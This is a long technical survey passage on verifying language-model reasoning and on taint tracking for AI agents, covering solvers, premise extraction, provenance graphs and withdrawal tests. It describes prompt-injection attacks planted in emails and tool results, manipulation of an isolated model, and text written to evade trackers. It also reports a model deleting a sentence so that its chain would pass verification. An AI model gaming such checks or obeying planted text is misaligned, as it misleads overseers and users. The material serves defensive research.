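A solver is more reliable than a language model at testing whether a conclusion follows, provided someone first translates the text into logic. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) has a language model translate each step into a formula. The solver Z3 then checks whether the earlier formulas contradict the new one or entail it. If they do neither, the model looks for further premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and the solver tests whether the step follows with these added. A second model can judge whether the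 added premises are acceptable.

For example, a chain goes from the claim that Charlie was born in 2005 to the claim that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The second claim doesn't follow from the first in formal logic, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. For a later step, VeriCoT finds a rule in the document that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. These premises make the argument explicit, and VeriCoT can label each one as coming from the context or from common sense.

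The translation needs careful reading even in this example. If the chain had contained "at most 15", the solver would not report a contradiction, contrary to the paper. The added premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with being at most 15 but does not establish it, so the correct verdict is that the claim lacks support.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about US tax law (SARA). The last column below is calculated from the figures they report.

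| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, passed | Right answers, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45% | 76% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25% | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA | 15% | 80% | 87% | 79% |

A pass was clearly informative for the logic puzzles but not for the biomedical questions. Only about 86 of the 340 biomedical chains passed, so a lead of three or four percentage points could easily be chance. Most chains that failed still had the right answer. The test compares only final answers, so it doesn't measure how often the method accepts a bad argument for a correct answer.

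Failures fell into three groups:

- **Ungrounded steps.** In one puzzle, the chain claimed that no animals ate each other except the mouse and the tiger. The puzzle also said that the rabbit ate the dog, although this had no bearing on the answer.
- **Contradictions.** A biomedical chain said that a type of channel admits molecules of up to 1,000 daltons and then used it to deliver larger ones.
- **Untranslatable steps.** A legal chain said that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which the solver's language could not express.

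When a chain fails, VeriCoT can send the result back to the model for revision. This raised the pass rate on ProofWriter from 45% to 60%, but the share of right answers among passing chains fell from 94% to 90%, and overall accuracy fell from 76% to 74%. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. In the legal example, the model got its chain to pass by deleting the sentence about jurisdiction, which was not needed for the formal argument but which a lawyer might have wanted to see.

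Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about the formulas cannot guarantee that the original text or the premises are correct. If the model mistranslates a step, the solver checks a different claim from the one in the text.

### Filtering premises before answering

*Audit-of-Understanding* checks premises before the model answers. The model first lists the premises that a question requires, then marks each as supported or missing in response to a second prompt. A third prompt instructs it to answer from the supported premises alone. If an essential premise is missing, the model should give a conditional answer or explain why it cannot answer exactly.

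The paper proves that if the audit makes no mistakes, the answer never depends on an unsupported premise. The proof assumes that the answer depends only on the question and the supported premises. But the prompt also contains the rejected premises, labelled as missing, and tells the model not to use them. Under the context rule for taint, they could still influence the answer. Deleting them before the final prompt would bring the method closer to what the proof assumes.

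A second result covers an auditor that makes mistakes. For each listed premise $i$, let $u_i$ be the probability that it is unsupported, $\beta_i$ the chance that the auditor passes it in that case, and $q_i$ the chance that the answer then uses it. Let $\alpha_i$ be the chance that the auditor rejects the premise when it is supported, $r_i$ the chance that the best answer would have used it, and $\Delta_i$ the most that losing it could cost. The extra risk compared with a perfect audit is then at most

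$$\sum_i \beta_i u_i q_i + \sum_i r_i \alpha_i \Delta_i.$$

Suppose each of five premises has a 20% chance of being unsupported, and the auditor passes 10% of the unsupported premises and rejects 5% of the supported ones. If the answer uses every premise that the auditor passes and the best answer uses every supported one, then $q_i = 1$ and $r_i = 0.8$. With $\Delta_i = 0.5$, each sum is 0.1, so the error rate is at most 20 percentage points higher than with a perfect auditor. Neither sum includes premises that the model failed to list.

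On arithmetic word problems, Mistral-7B scored 48% on GSM8K, 64% on MultiArith and 74% on SVAMP with the method, 4 to 8 points better than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The headline gain of 45 points on MultiArith is measured against a majority vote among twenty answers, which did unusually badly in these tests. Phi-3.5, a more capable small model, improved only marginally.

DeepSeek-7B scored 90% on GSM8K but only 52% on MultiArith. This is odd because MultiArith problems are generally easier, and the paper doesn't explain it. The paper also claims that the method makes reasoning more faithful, but it reports only the accuracy of final answers, and a model could ignore the audit and still score well. As the paper notes, the method depends on the model's ability to judge its own assumptions, and a weak model may be too strict or too lenient.

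### Newer models and longer reasoning

The tests above covered mostly short mathematical solutions and used models released between 2023 and 2025, many of them small. Newer reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they try different approaches, backtrack and correct themselves. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) applied PARC's aggregative extraction to such traces in ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for finding reasoning errors. The tool combines the premise links with web searches for factual claims and the Z3 solver for logical steps.

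ReasonDiag was tested using GPT-5 on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled. It found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors. A simple prompt asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were errors. The simple prompt had the better F1 score, 0.47 to 0.39. On one trace of 154 sentences, ReasonDiag found every error, but only 5% of the sentences it flagged were errors.

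About 44% of the false alarms came from propagation, in which an early mistake by the checker led it to wrongly flag later steps. The same weakness appeared when PARC checked correct solutions, but in longer chains an early mistake can affect more steps. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how many of the links were wrong.

A wrongly flagged step does less harm when a person can trace it back to its source. One of the 16 participants in Chen and colleagues' user study followed a wrong answer back through a 97-step trace to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another found a baseball statistic that the model had introduced with "I'm not sure" and later treated as fact. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. The researchers don't report how many errors participants would have found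 by reading the plain text.

Outsiders often cannot see a model's full reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues found in March 2026 that OpenAI and Google showed both ordinary users and developers only summaries of their models' reasoning. Extracting premises from a summary recovers at best the summary's premises, which may differ from those in the full trace. Even the full written steps may not have caused the answer.

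*ReasoningFlow* (2026) tested newer models on identifying the links in reasoning traces and labeling the type of each. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.65 against manual annotations. GPT-4o's equivalent scores for PARC were 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.78 on MATH, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that newer models are worse.

People who check labels by correcting a model's annotations may leave doubtful links alone, which would make the labels look more accurate than they are. *ReasoningFlow* used this method on 30 traces, and the model's original annotations scored 0.87 against the corrected versions. The researchers who checked PARC's reference labels also started from a model's annotations, so the low rate of disagreement they found may understate the errors.

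Outside mathematics, *SearchAtlas* (2026) reconstructed how agents used evidence while searching for answers. Four models built graphs that scored between 0.81 and 0.86 against 100 graphs that people had adjudicated. These scores are encouraging, but links between searches and the results that prompted them may be easier to identify than the premises of an argument. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sets a similar task for questions that require several documents, and tells the model to leave out indirect links.

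Other recent work still relies on weak extraction. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) labels every pair of steps separately with Llama 3.1 8B. In the PARC tests, pairwise questions reduced precision for both models tested with them, and Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of only 51% to 66% even with the aggregative method. Conclusions about the shape of a model's reasoning may therefore partly reflect errors by the model that built the graph.

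### Assumptions nobody wrote down

A graph extracted from a text has no node for an assumption the text never states. PARC excludes such assumptions by definition, because it requires a step's premises to be earlier steps. In the pump example, no source states that the seal is what limits the temperature. A lenient checker may fill this in from its own knowledge and pass the step, while a strict one may report a logical error. Neither records the assumption for an engineer to question or withdraw later.

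VeriCoT's results suggest that such gaps are very common. Without premise generation, the share of chains that passed fell from 45% to 3% on ProofWriter, from 25% to 3% on BioASQ and from 15% to 0.6% on SARA. Some of the missing premises are trivial, such as the fact that a mouse and a tiger are different animals. ReasonDiag's solver treats even a small unstated assumption as a failure, which probably adds to its false alarms.

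A model asked to generate missing premises may invent a convenient one to make a step follow. In the VeriCoT tests, a model judge accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises but rated only 77% to 81% as necessary. An unnecessary premise makes the conclusion look more fragile than it is. For the pump, the model might well supply "the seal limits the temperature". That premise is plausible but could be false for this particular pump, and neither the solver nor a judge without the pump's specifications could detect the error.

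Comparing several attempts at the same problem can recover some omitted premises. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) merges reasoning traces into one graph and keeps the steps that many of them share, so a premise missing from one trace can come from the others. This doesn't help when every trace makes the same unstated assumption, and it can discard a correct premise that only one trace states.

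Sometimes the omission is a question the reasoner should have asked. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of reasoning failures, describes a multi-round clinical evaluation in which models gave coherent explanations but sometimes committed to an answer without requesting decisive evidence. Every written step in such an explanation can follow from its premises, so a checker may find nothing to flag.

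## Tests of taint tracking through language models and agents

A premise graph recovered from written reasoning is only as good as what the model wrote down. Taint tracking doesn't depend on that text, because ordinary software attaches the labels and passes them on. But the safe rule for language models gives each output the combined labels of everything in the context, so nearly everything soon becomes tainted.

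Five recent projects try to mark less data as tainted without missing real influence. Their developers ran nearly all the tests themselves, under conditions they chose. They used simulated applications, constructed examples and code from public repositories, not agents in everyday use.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a planner for AI agents. A planner is the program that sends an agent's conversation to the model and carries out the tool calls the model proposes. A basic planner adds every tool result to the conversation and joins the labels, so once an untrusted email arrives, the policy blocks every consequential call for the rest of the task.

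FIDES first compares the label of a tool result with the label of the conversation. If the result would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model can read the trusted fields of an email while the subject and body stay hidden. The model then has three ways to use the hidden text:

1. It can pass the variable's name to a tool. The planner inserts the content just before the call, so the text never enters the conversation.
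2. It can put a question about the text to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the taint.
3. It can open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted, as with a basic planner.

The call and its arguments carry separate labels, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but accept an untrusted body. An assistant could forward the forum post about the pump seal to an engineer without reading it. Using the post to decide whether to start the pump is harder, because a model has to read it and the model's answer has to affect what the agent does next. Costa and colleagues also note that hostile text can manipulate the isolated model, for instance into returning an empty summary. FIDES then protects the choice of action but not the accuracy of the summary.

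The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. It has 97 user tasks and 36 goals that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out through planted text. The table gives results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers read and judged harmless or wrongly scored. The task figures are averages over the four applications, with the tasks run without attacks.

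| Planner | Successful attacks, no policy | Successful attacks, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Variables only, never opened | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The policy check stopped every attack with all three planners, including the basic one. With the check in place, FIDES raised task completion by about eight percentage points, or 16 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But hiding text itself reduced task completion. Without any policy, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic planner. The paper's introduction gives this drop as 6.3%, which doesn't match the GPT-4o results.

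Hiding text helps only where the policy would otherwise block something. The policy allows many travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so the basic planner completed 73% of the travel tasks under the policy and FIDES only 41%, partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. Other tasks failed because the policy blocks them by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the labels provide no way to distinguish such a file from an attack.

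The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but an organisation labelling its own data has no list of attacks to work from. They also ran the test without restricting answers to fixed types such as yes or no, so the results don't show how well that restriction works.

Some of the discounted cases were attacks that changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions. Discounting them is reasonable in a test of whether attackers can take control of an agent, but such attacks could still mislead a person relying on the answer.

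In one task, the agent made a decision that was free of taint but poorly supported. The user asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The untrusted subject lines were hidden, so the agent saw only details such as amounts and dates. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the subject lines, which could have explained the payment. The agent broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

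### Regenerating the answer from fewer sources

The method of Siddiqui and colleagues leaves the untrusted documents in the context for a first answer and then tests whether that answer needed them. The test uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens and a set of documents $C$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C) = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid C, y_{<i})\Bigr)^{-1/n}.$$

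A smaller set $S$ passes if $\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid S) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C) \le \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the developer sets. Suppose the model gives every token of the pump answer a probability of 0.8 when it has all four sources. The perplexity is then $1/0.8 = 1.25$. If the probability falls to 0.7 without the forum post, the perplexity rises by 0.18 to 1.43, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 used in the agent tests. The system then generates a new answer from the other three sources and returns it as trusted. If the probability fell to 0.65 instead, the perplexity would rise by 0.29, and the answer would stay untrusted.

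With two labels, one such test is enough. If 14 documents each have their own label, there are 16,384 possible combinations, so the system starts from the full set and abandons a line of search when a test fails. This shortcut finds every minimal set only if adding a document never makes the answer less likely, which isn't always true because irrelevant documents can distract a model.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the method with introspection, in which the model itself names the documents that influenced its answer.

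| Test | Measure | Method, 7B / 70B | Introspection, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | All minimal sets identified exactly | 86% / 86% | 2% / 13% |
| News articles | Label improved where possible | 57% / 39% | – |
| Agent conversations | Label improved where possible | 85% / 95% | 45% / 80% |

The 7B and 70B models are the smaller and larger versions of Llama 2, an older open model. The paper's headline gain of 85% is relative to joining all the labels, which never improves a label. The figure represents 17 of 20 conversations that the researchers wrote by hand, each with at most two retrieved documents. The news test is larger and less favourable, with only 647 of its 3,465 questions allowing a better label.

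In the news test with the smaller model, 23% of the improved labels omitted a source that the original answer needed, so attaching one of those labels to the original answer would under-taint it. The narrower label is justified only because the system returns the regenerated answer instead. The documents' own labels must also be correct, and ordinary software must remove the excluded documents.

Quality, measured as the new answer's similarity to a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 to 0.34 lower in the agent conversations that needed the untrusted document. It barely changed where the document was unnecessary. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a system that knows in advance that it needs a trusted answer can retrieve only trusted documents and skip the search. The method is therefore most useful when nobody yet knows how the answer will be used.

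A trusted document that repeats an untrusted claim will also make the answer trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a convenient form of endorsement, as when an administrator confirms advice from an unknown website. But the answer would also become trusted if the laboratory report had merely copied its temperature from the forum post, even though nobody had checked it.

### How much of an input survives a model call

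Many ordinary programs call a language model with a prompt template and fill in its slots, called placeholders, as they run. The model's output may then go to a sink, such as a function that executes code. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies what happens to a placeholder's content as it passes through the model. The scale has five levels, shown here for a long forum post that recommends a seal.

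| Level | What survives | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | A sentence copied from the post |
| 3 | The meaning | The same recommendation in other words |
| 2 | The main points | A two-line summary |
| 1 | A single signal | "Yes", or a score of 4 out of 5 |
| 0 | Nothing visible | An answer that shows no trace of the post |

They also record whether the output is prose, structured data or something executable, since a command is more dangerous in a form that a program will run. They combined the two scales and reviewed examples to produce 25 categories, which they applied to 8,119 pairs of placeholders and outputs from public Python programs. A program inferred plausible values for the placeholders from the code and then ran the prompts, so the outputs are not records of real use. Three language models assigned the categories, and a category counted if at least two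 of them assigned it.

Their tool, PRISM, reduces all this to whether or not each placeholder propagates. A placeholder doesn't propagate if the model ignored it, lacked the context or ability to use it, or refused the request. All other placeholders propagate, so a one-word decision carries the same taint as a copied paragraph. Only 7% of the placeholders were fully blocked.

To test PRISM for security, Xu and colleagues took 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous sink from 62 files. Three reviewers decided by majority vote that someone who controlled the placeholder could get content through to the sink in 110 of the pairs. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

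| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed flows | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint everything | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% | 0 | 243 |
| Ask a model directly (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% | 35 | 54 |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% | 7 | 39 |

The paper's discussion of errors gives 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, which fits none of its reported results.

Tainting everything has low precision mostly because the program often doesn't send the model's output to the sink, rather than because of how the language model handles its input. PRISM checks for this in a separate step, in which a model traces the code from the output to the sink. Only 30 of the 353 pairs had the category "ignored", by far the most common of the four categories that block a placeholder, so the code-tracing step must account for most of the 204 false alarms that PRISM avoids. The paper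 doesn't test this step with every placeholder treated as propagating, so it is unclear how much the categories contribute.

An input can also reach a sink without creating a vulnerability. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, searched 67 repositories of agent code and found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations, 41% of which showed evidence of depending on some input. Cui checked a separate set of 22 behaviours by reproducing them. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and 20 had effective safeguards under the conditions tested.

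The reviewers judged that 4 of the 30 "ignored" pairs could still carry content to the sink. The category describes a single output, whereas the reviewers considered any value an attacker might supply. A placeholder that has no visible effect on the output in one run can affect it in another, which is why noninterference compares all possible inputs.

F1 weights missed flows and false alarms equally, but they are rarely equally serious. Compared with tainting everything, PRISM avoids 204 false alarms and misses 7 flows. If one missed flow does more harm than about 29 false alarms, tainting everything is the better policy despite its much lower F1. A missed flow could plausibly do that much harm when an agent can start a pump, but probably not when an engineer is deciding which notes to reread.

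### Choosing a miss rate in advance

PRISM's miss rate is known only after the test. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets the user set a limit beforehand. The tool uses the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, to estimate whether an output used each placeholder. Labelled examples from other repositories then determine how strong the evidence must be before the tool drops a taint label. This technique, conformal prediction, limits the chance of missing a true flow to a value $\alpha$ that the user chooses.

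With $\alpha$ set to 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows across four open models. It removed 44% to 66% of spurious flows, 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best competing method. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while asking a language model takes about 13 seconds per placeholder.

Still, only a small share of labels is removed at each call, because only 12% to 14% of the placeholders in these programs didn't reach the output. Removing about half of those labels clears roughly 5% to 9% of all placeholders. In a test with an agent, Sightline likewise removed about half of the labels from inputs that weren't used in the output. No attack got through a policy that blocked consequential calls carrying untrusted labels.

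The 1% limit applies to the average miss rate across call sites, the places in a program that call a model, so one unusual call site could have a much higher rate. The limit also assumes that new call sites resemble those used for calibration. An attacker who writes text to evade the tracker breaks that assumption, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold against such attacks.

Missed flows add up along a chain of calls, as missed premise links do. If each call independently missed 1% of flows, about 10% would lose their label over ten calls. The 1% also excludes influence that leaves no visible trace, because Sightline counts a flow as true only if the output visibly reflects the placeholder's content or a decision drawn from it.

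### Auditing an agent's log after the run

*Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, which examines the full log of an agent's run after it ends. It therefore cannot block a harmful action, but it can show which sources led to one. NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph whose nodes are tool calls. Each edge records a source label, the method that found the connection and a confidence score.

The graph also covers stored memory. When an agent saves a note, NeuroTaint saves the note's source labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the note. If the assistant saved K and used it three days later to plan maintenance, the plan would still be linked to the forum post. A tracker that discards its labels at the end of each session would lose this chain taint.

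When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint looks for content from every source that the graph connects to the call. It applies four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. It adds a unique marker to each source's text beforehand and looks for that marker in the call.
2. It looks for shared sequences of characters.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts numerically, which can detect paraphrases and translations.
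4. It repeats this comparison with short passages of the source, because one relevant paragraph barely affects the score of a long web page.

Similar content doesn't prove that one text came from the other. The forum post and the laboratory report both state the seal's temperature tolerance, so an answer based only on the report would also resemble the post. In most of NeuroTaint's false alarms, the output similarly shared a topic with the untrusted source, or the model could have produced it from general knowledge.

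If none of the four checks succeeds, NeuroTaint tests for implicit influence. It replaces the source's text in the log with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that a search found nothing. A language model then judges whether the agent would still have made the same call.

The main test used TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content reaches a sink in half of the scenarios. The last row is calculated for comparison.

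| Method | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 200 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

NeuroTaint's developers also built TaintBench, which focuses on the kinds of flow their tool was designed to find. On two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two systems scored almost the same. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, not information flow, so their scores don't show which system tracks flow better.

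F1 also penalises a system that over-taints for safety. But over-tainting alone cannot explain why FIDES scored worse than flagging every scenario would, because FIDES also missed 92 flows. Forty of those were in four frameworks where it flagged nothing. In the other 16 frameworks, it found 108 of 160 flows, or 68%. The lack of any flags in four frameworks looks more like a problem with how the comparison connected FIDES to them than a failure of its propagation rule. The comparison also uses FIDES to detect paths between tools, although Costa and colleagues designed it to hide text and block calls while an agent is running.

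NeuroTaint's own score also calls for some caution. Most of its comparisons of meaning used a similarity threshold of 0.60, but "safe-control policies" used 0.95, according to the paper. If these policies applied to the scenarios without propagation, NeuroTaint was stricter in the cases where a match would have been a false alarm. Someone auditing a real log wouldn't know in advance which threshold to choose.

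The benchmark also labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, regardless of what happened in a particular run. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547 when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran the agent. *Ghost in the Agent* attributes the drop partly to attacks that the model stopped before they reached a sink. In those cases, a correct finding of "no flow" is counted as a miss.

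NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 flows that depended on implicit influence. According to the published prompt, however, the judge only predicts what the agent would have done, and its confidence score is its own estimate. NeuroTaint also replaces one source at a time. If the forum post and the laboratory report each give the agent enough reason to act, replacing just one won't change the action, so the check may find that neither mattered. *Sightline* measured the same weakness in methods that remove one input at a time. When another input repeated the same content, these methods scored between 54 and 69 at distinguishing used inputs from unused ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

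## Tests that withdraw an input and see which conclusions fall

Most of the tests so far compared recorded links or taint labels with ones that people or other models had judged correct. A withdrawal test doesn't need such a judgement. A support label implies what removing a source will do, so the tester removes the source and checks whether that happens.

In the pump example, a tester can use K's label, {A, B, C}, {B, D}, to predict whether K will hold for each of the 16 selections of the four sources. K should hold in five of them and fail in eleven. A plain list of the four sources would show only that losing any of them might matter.

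A wrong label can cause the system to keep a claim that has lost its support or delete one that still has some. The first mistake is usually worse because nobody notices it.

### Testing labels that the model wrote

Choudhary ran this test on the knowledge graph built from 300 cancer abstracts, 61 of them retracted. The graph contains claims from the abstracts, links derived by rules, 165 merges (decisions that two names mean the same thing), and 59 summaries of groups of related entities. As Claude Sonnet wrote each merge and summary, it had to list alternative sets of source statements that supported it, each set supposedly sufficient on its own. These lists are de Kleer's support labels, except that the model reports them instead of a program computing them.

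Choudhary made two withdrawals, one of the 61 retracted papers and the other of every statement, from any paper, that used a relation judged unsound. The model then reviewed each merge or summary whose label included something removed. It saw only the remaining evidence and judged five times whether it would still reach the same result. The result stood if the model said yes four or five times and fell if it said yes once or never. Choudhary excluded cases with two or three yes answers.

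A test based on five answers is imprecise. If the model would reach a result 60% of the time, the test has a 34% chance of finding that the result stands, a 9% chance of finding that it falls and a 58% chance of leaving it undecided.

The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Withdrawn | Result tested | Decided cases | Label correct | Wrongly kept | Wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
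| Retracted papers | Merges | 19 | 13 (68%) | 4 | 2 |
| Retracted papers | Summaries | 6 | 2 (33%) | 4 | 0 |
| Unsound relation | Merges | 26 | 22 (85%) | 3 | 1 |
| Unsound relation | Summaries | 22 | 8 (36%) | 14 | 0 |

Whenever the labels were wrong about a summary, they kept text that the model would no longer write. Choudhary also reports that 27 of the 28 decided summaries fell. Together, the figures imply that the labels predicted 19 summaries would survive and that only one of them did.

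Because these samples are small, especially the six summaries, Choudhary repeated the test with ten more random tenths of the papers and pooled the results. The labels wrongly kept 18% of 238 merges and 41% of 109 summaries. The same summary can appear several times in this pool, so the cases are not fully independent, but the gap between merges and summaries remained. The gap also appeared in a graph of 150 US Supreme Court opinions, where the labels were correct for 76% to 80% of merges and 13% to 44% of summaries. The error rate for summaries depended on which model built the graph. When Claude Opus 5.5 built the cancer graph, its labels wrongly kept 8% of summaries after the retractions, compared with 67% for Sonnet.

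The test examines only results whose labels list a withdrawn input. If the model relied on a retracted paper but left it out of the label, that result stays in the graph unchecked. The true share of wrongly kept results may therefore be higher than these figures.

### Why one label for a whole summary fails

The summary labels failed largely because of how the software stored them. The prompt called for the facts behind each sentence, but the software put all the answers in one list and treated the facts for any one sentence as enough to support the whole summary.

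Suppose a summary of the pump evidence has two sentences, "The seal is of type X" and "Type X tolerates 60 °C". The model gives {A, B} as support for the first and {C} for the second. If the summary's label puts both sets in a single list, it records them as alternatives, either of which would support the whole summary, when the summary needs both. If an engineer then withdraws C, the forum post, both sentences are kept because {A, B} remains, although nothing supports the second sentence any more.

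Choudhary tried two other formats. When the prompt asked only for sets that support the whole summary, the labels were correct in 100% of decided cases after the retractions and 90% after the removal of the relation. But the model listed more than one support set for only 10 of the 59 summaries, down from 46, so almost any withdrawal deleted the whole summary.

With a separate label for each sentence, agreement was 100% after the retractions and 88% after the removal of the relation. Deleting only the sentences that had fallen saved at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. Most of this improvement comes from making the deletions smaller. All 61 decided sentences fell after the retractions, so deleting every sentence that touched a retracted paper would also have scored 100%. After the removal of the relation, 103 of 121 sentences fell, so the same rule would have scored 85%, compared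 with 88% for the labels. The reported errors imply that the labels predicted survival for 13 of the 121 sentences and were right about eight.

The format also led the model to write 857 sentences averaging 7 words, instead of the previous 181 averaging 16. Nearly two-thirds of the new sentences relied on a single source statement, which makes them easy to label correctly. Choudhary leaves open whether readers would still find these summaries useful.

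### Why rebuilding does not settle the question

Building the graph again without the withdrawn papers and comparing the two versions does not show which differences came from the withdrawal, because builds vary even when the input is the same. Choudhary found that two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed 6,248.

Most of the 29,475 differences were links that rules derived from claims, so one differing claim could produce many differing links. But the claims also varied. If both builds extracted about as many claims as the main graph, they shared only about 40% of them. No summary appeared in both builds, probably because any change in wording made a summary count as different. Some of the variation may therefore be harmless rewording.

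A fresh build without the retracted papers should have varied as much as the other rebuild. The difference was much smaller, at 6,248, which makes sense only if that build reused the model's earlier answers for the remaining papers, and the software did store answers. Rebuilding could therefore be much more informative if the system queried the model again only where its input had changed. Choudhary likewise notes that storing decisions would reduce the noise, and that a fully deterministic builder would have none.

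Stored answers can also introduce errors. The software once saved a message about a usage limit as if it were the model's answer and returned it for 1,123 prompts. Two builds then extracted nothing, including one that was about to be used as the comparison build. A separate check for empty graphs caught the mistake. The withdrawal test would have missed it, because that test uses the stored decisions without checking them.

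### What a search returns after a withdrawal

To see what a user would notice, Choudhary ran 300 keyword searches and counted those with at least one fallen result in the top ten. Existing systems typically delete a claim only when every paper that states it has been removed, and leave merges, derived links and summaries in place.

| What the maintainer does | Contaminated searches, retracted papers | Contaminated searches, unsound relation |
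|---|---|---|
| Deletes only the extracted claims | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follows all the labels | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follows the labels but deletes every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Before any clean-up, the figures were 32.2% and 36.8%, so the usual method achieved little or nothing. Following the labels produced nearly all of the improvement, even though many summary labels were wrong. Ignoring the summary labels lowered the figure further, but only from 0.8% to 0.4%, a difference of about one search in 300.

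Deleting everything connected to a withdrawn statement eliminated contamination and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the results that a perfect maintainer would have returned. This may be the better choice when a false result would do serious harm. The alternatives in a support label are worth having when losing good results is also harmful.

The limits of the test also apply to these figures. "Contaminated" means that the model would no longer produce the result, and the count misses labels that omit a withdrawn paper. A program that follows chains of links could also pass through a fallen link that never appears in its search results.

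### Exact withdrawal over recorded links

Choudhary's labels can fail because the model chose what to put in them. Another approach is to prove what a program does with a record and separately measure how well a model fills it in. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for long conversations, in which a model may keep relying on something the speakers have since given up.

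One language model classifies each utterance as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis, supporting or undermining one, revising or resolving one, introducing a new idea, or asking a question. It also extracts the claims and the links between them. Ordinary software then updates a dependency map that records what each claim depends on and whether the claim is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

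Before the assistant's next statement goes out, the software can check whether it is grounded. It begins at the record for that statement and follows the links to everything beneath it. If $\mathrm{Dep}^*(c)$ is the set of all records it reaches from $c$, including $c$, and $S$ is the set of records that are active or resolved, then

$$c \text{ is grounded exactly when } \mathrm{Dep}^*(c) \subseteq S.$$

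When a record is withdrawn, the software follows the same links in the opposite direction and lists every record that depends on it, directly or through other records. In one example conversation, a team chooses a software library partly because a plan for long-running documents is still unconfirmed. If the plan is later confirmed, the software lists the choice of library for review but not an unrelated decision about access control.

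He and colleagues prove that this list contains exactly the records with a recorded path to the withdrawn one. They also prove that the remaining active records do not attack one another, provided the update rules were followed. Both searches take time proportional to the size of the map and need no further calls to a language model.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the system flags "exactly the conclusions that lose support". That doesn't follow, because the map, like PARC, keeps one set of supports per claim and cannot record alternatives. Withdrawing the forum post would flag S2 and K even though the laboratory report would still support them.

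Additional support therefore makes a claim look more fragile. In another example conversation, an engineer called Carol repeats a colleague's hypothesis, and the map records her remark as support for it. If she took the remark back, the software would flag the hypothesis, even though her colleague's evidence had not changed.

A statement can also count as "grounded" without having enough evidence. An active hypothesis with no recorded supports passes the check because nothing beneath it has been abandoned. Two active claims that rest only on each other also pass, though de Kleer's labels would show them as unsupported. The check does reliably find statements that depend on something the speakers gave up, provided the map records the dependence.

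### Results with supplied and extracted updates

He and colleagues used two benchmarks that come with structured updates, so they could test the map with and without extraction errors. In ReviseQA, a model judges a conclusion after each of seven edits to the premises. In FactConsolidation, a model reads a long series of numbered facts, 35% to 40% of which are later replaced, and answers questions that need the current values. The table shows results with the supplied updates for the smallest and largest of the five models that answered the questions.

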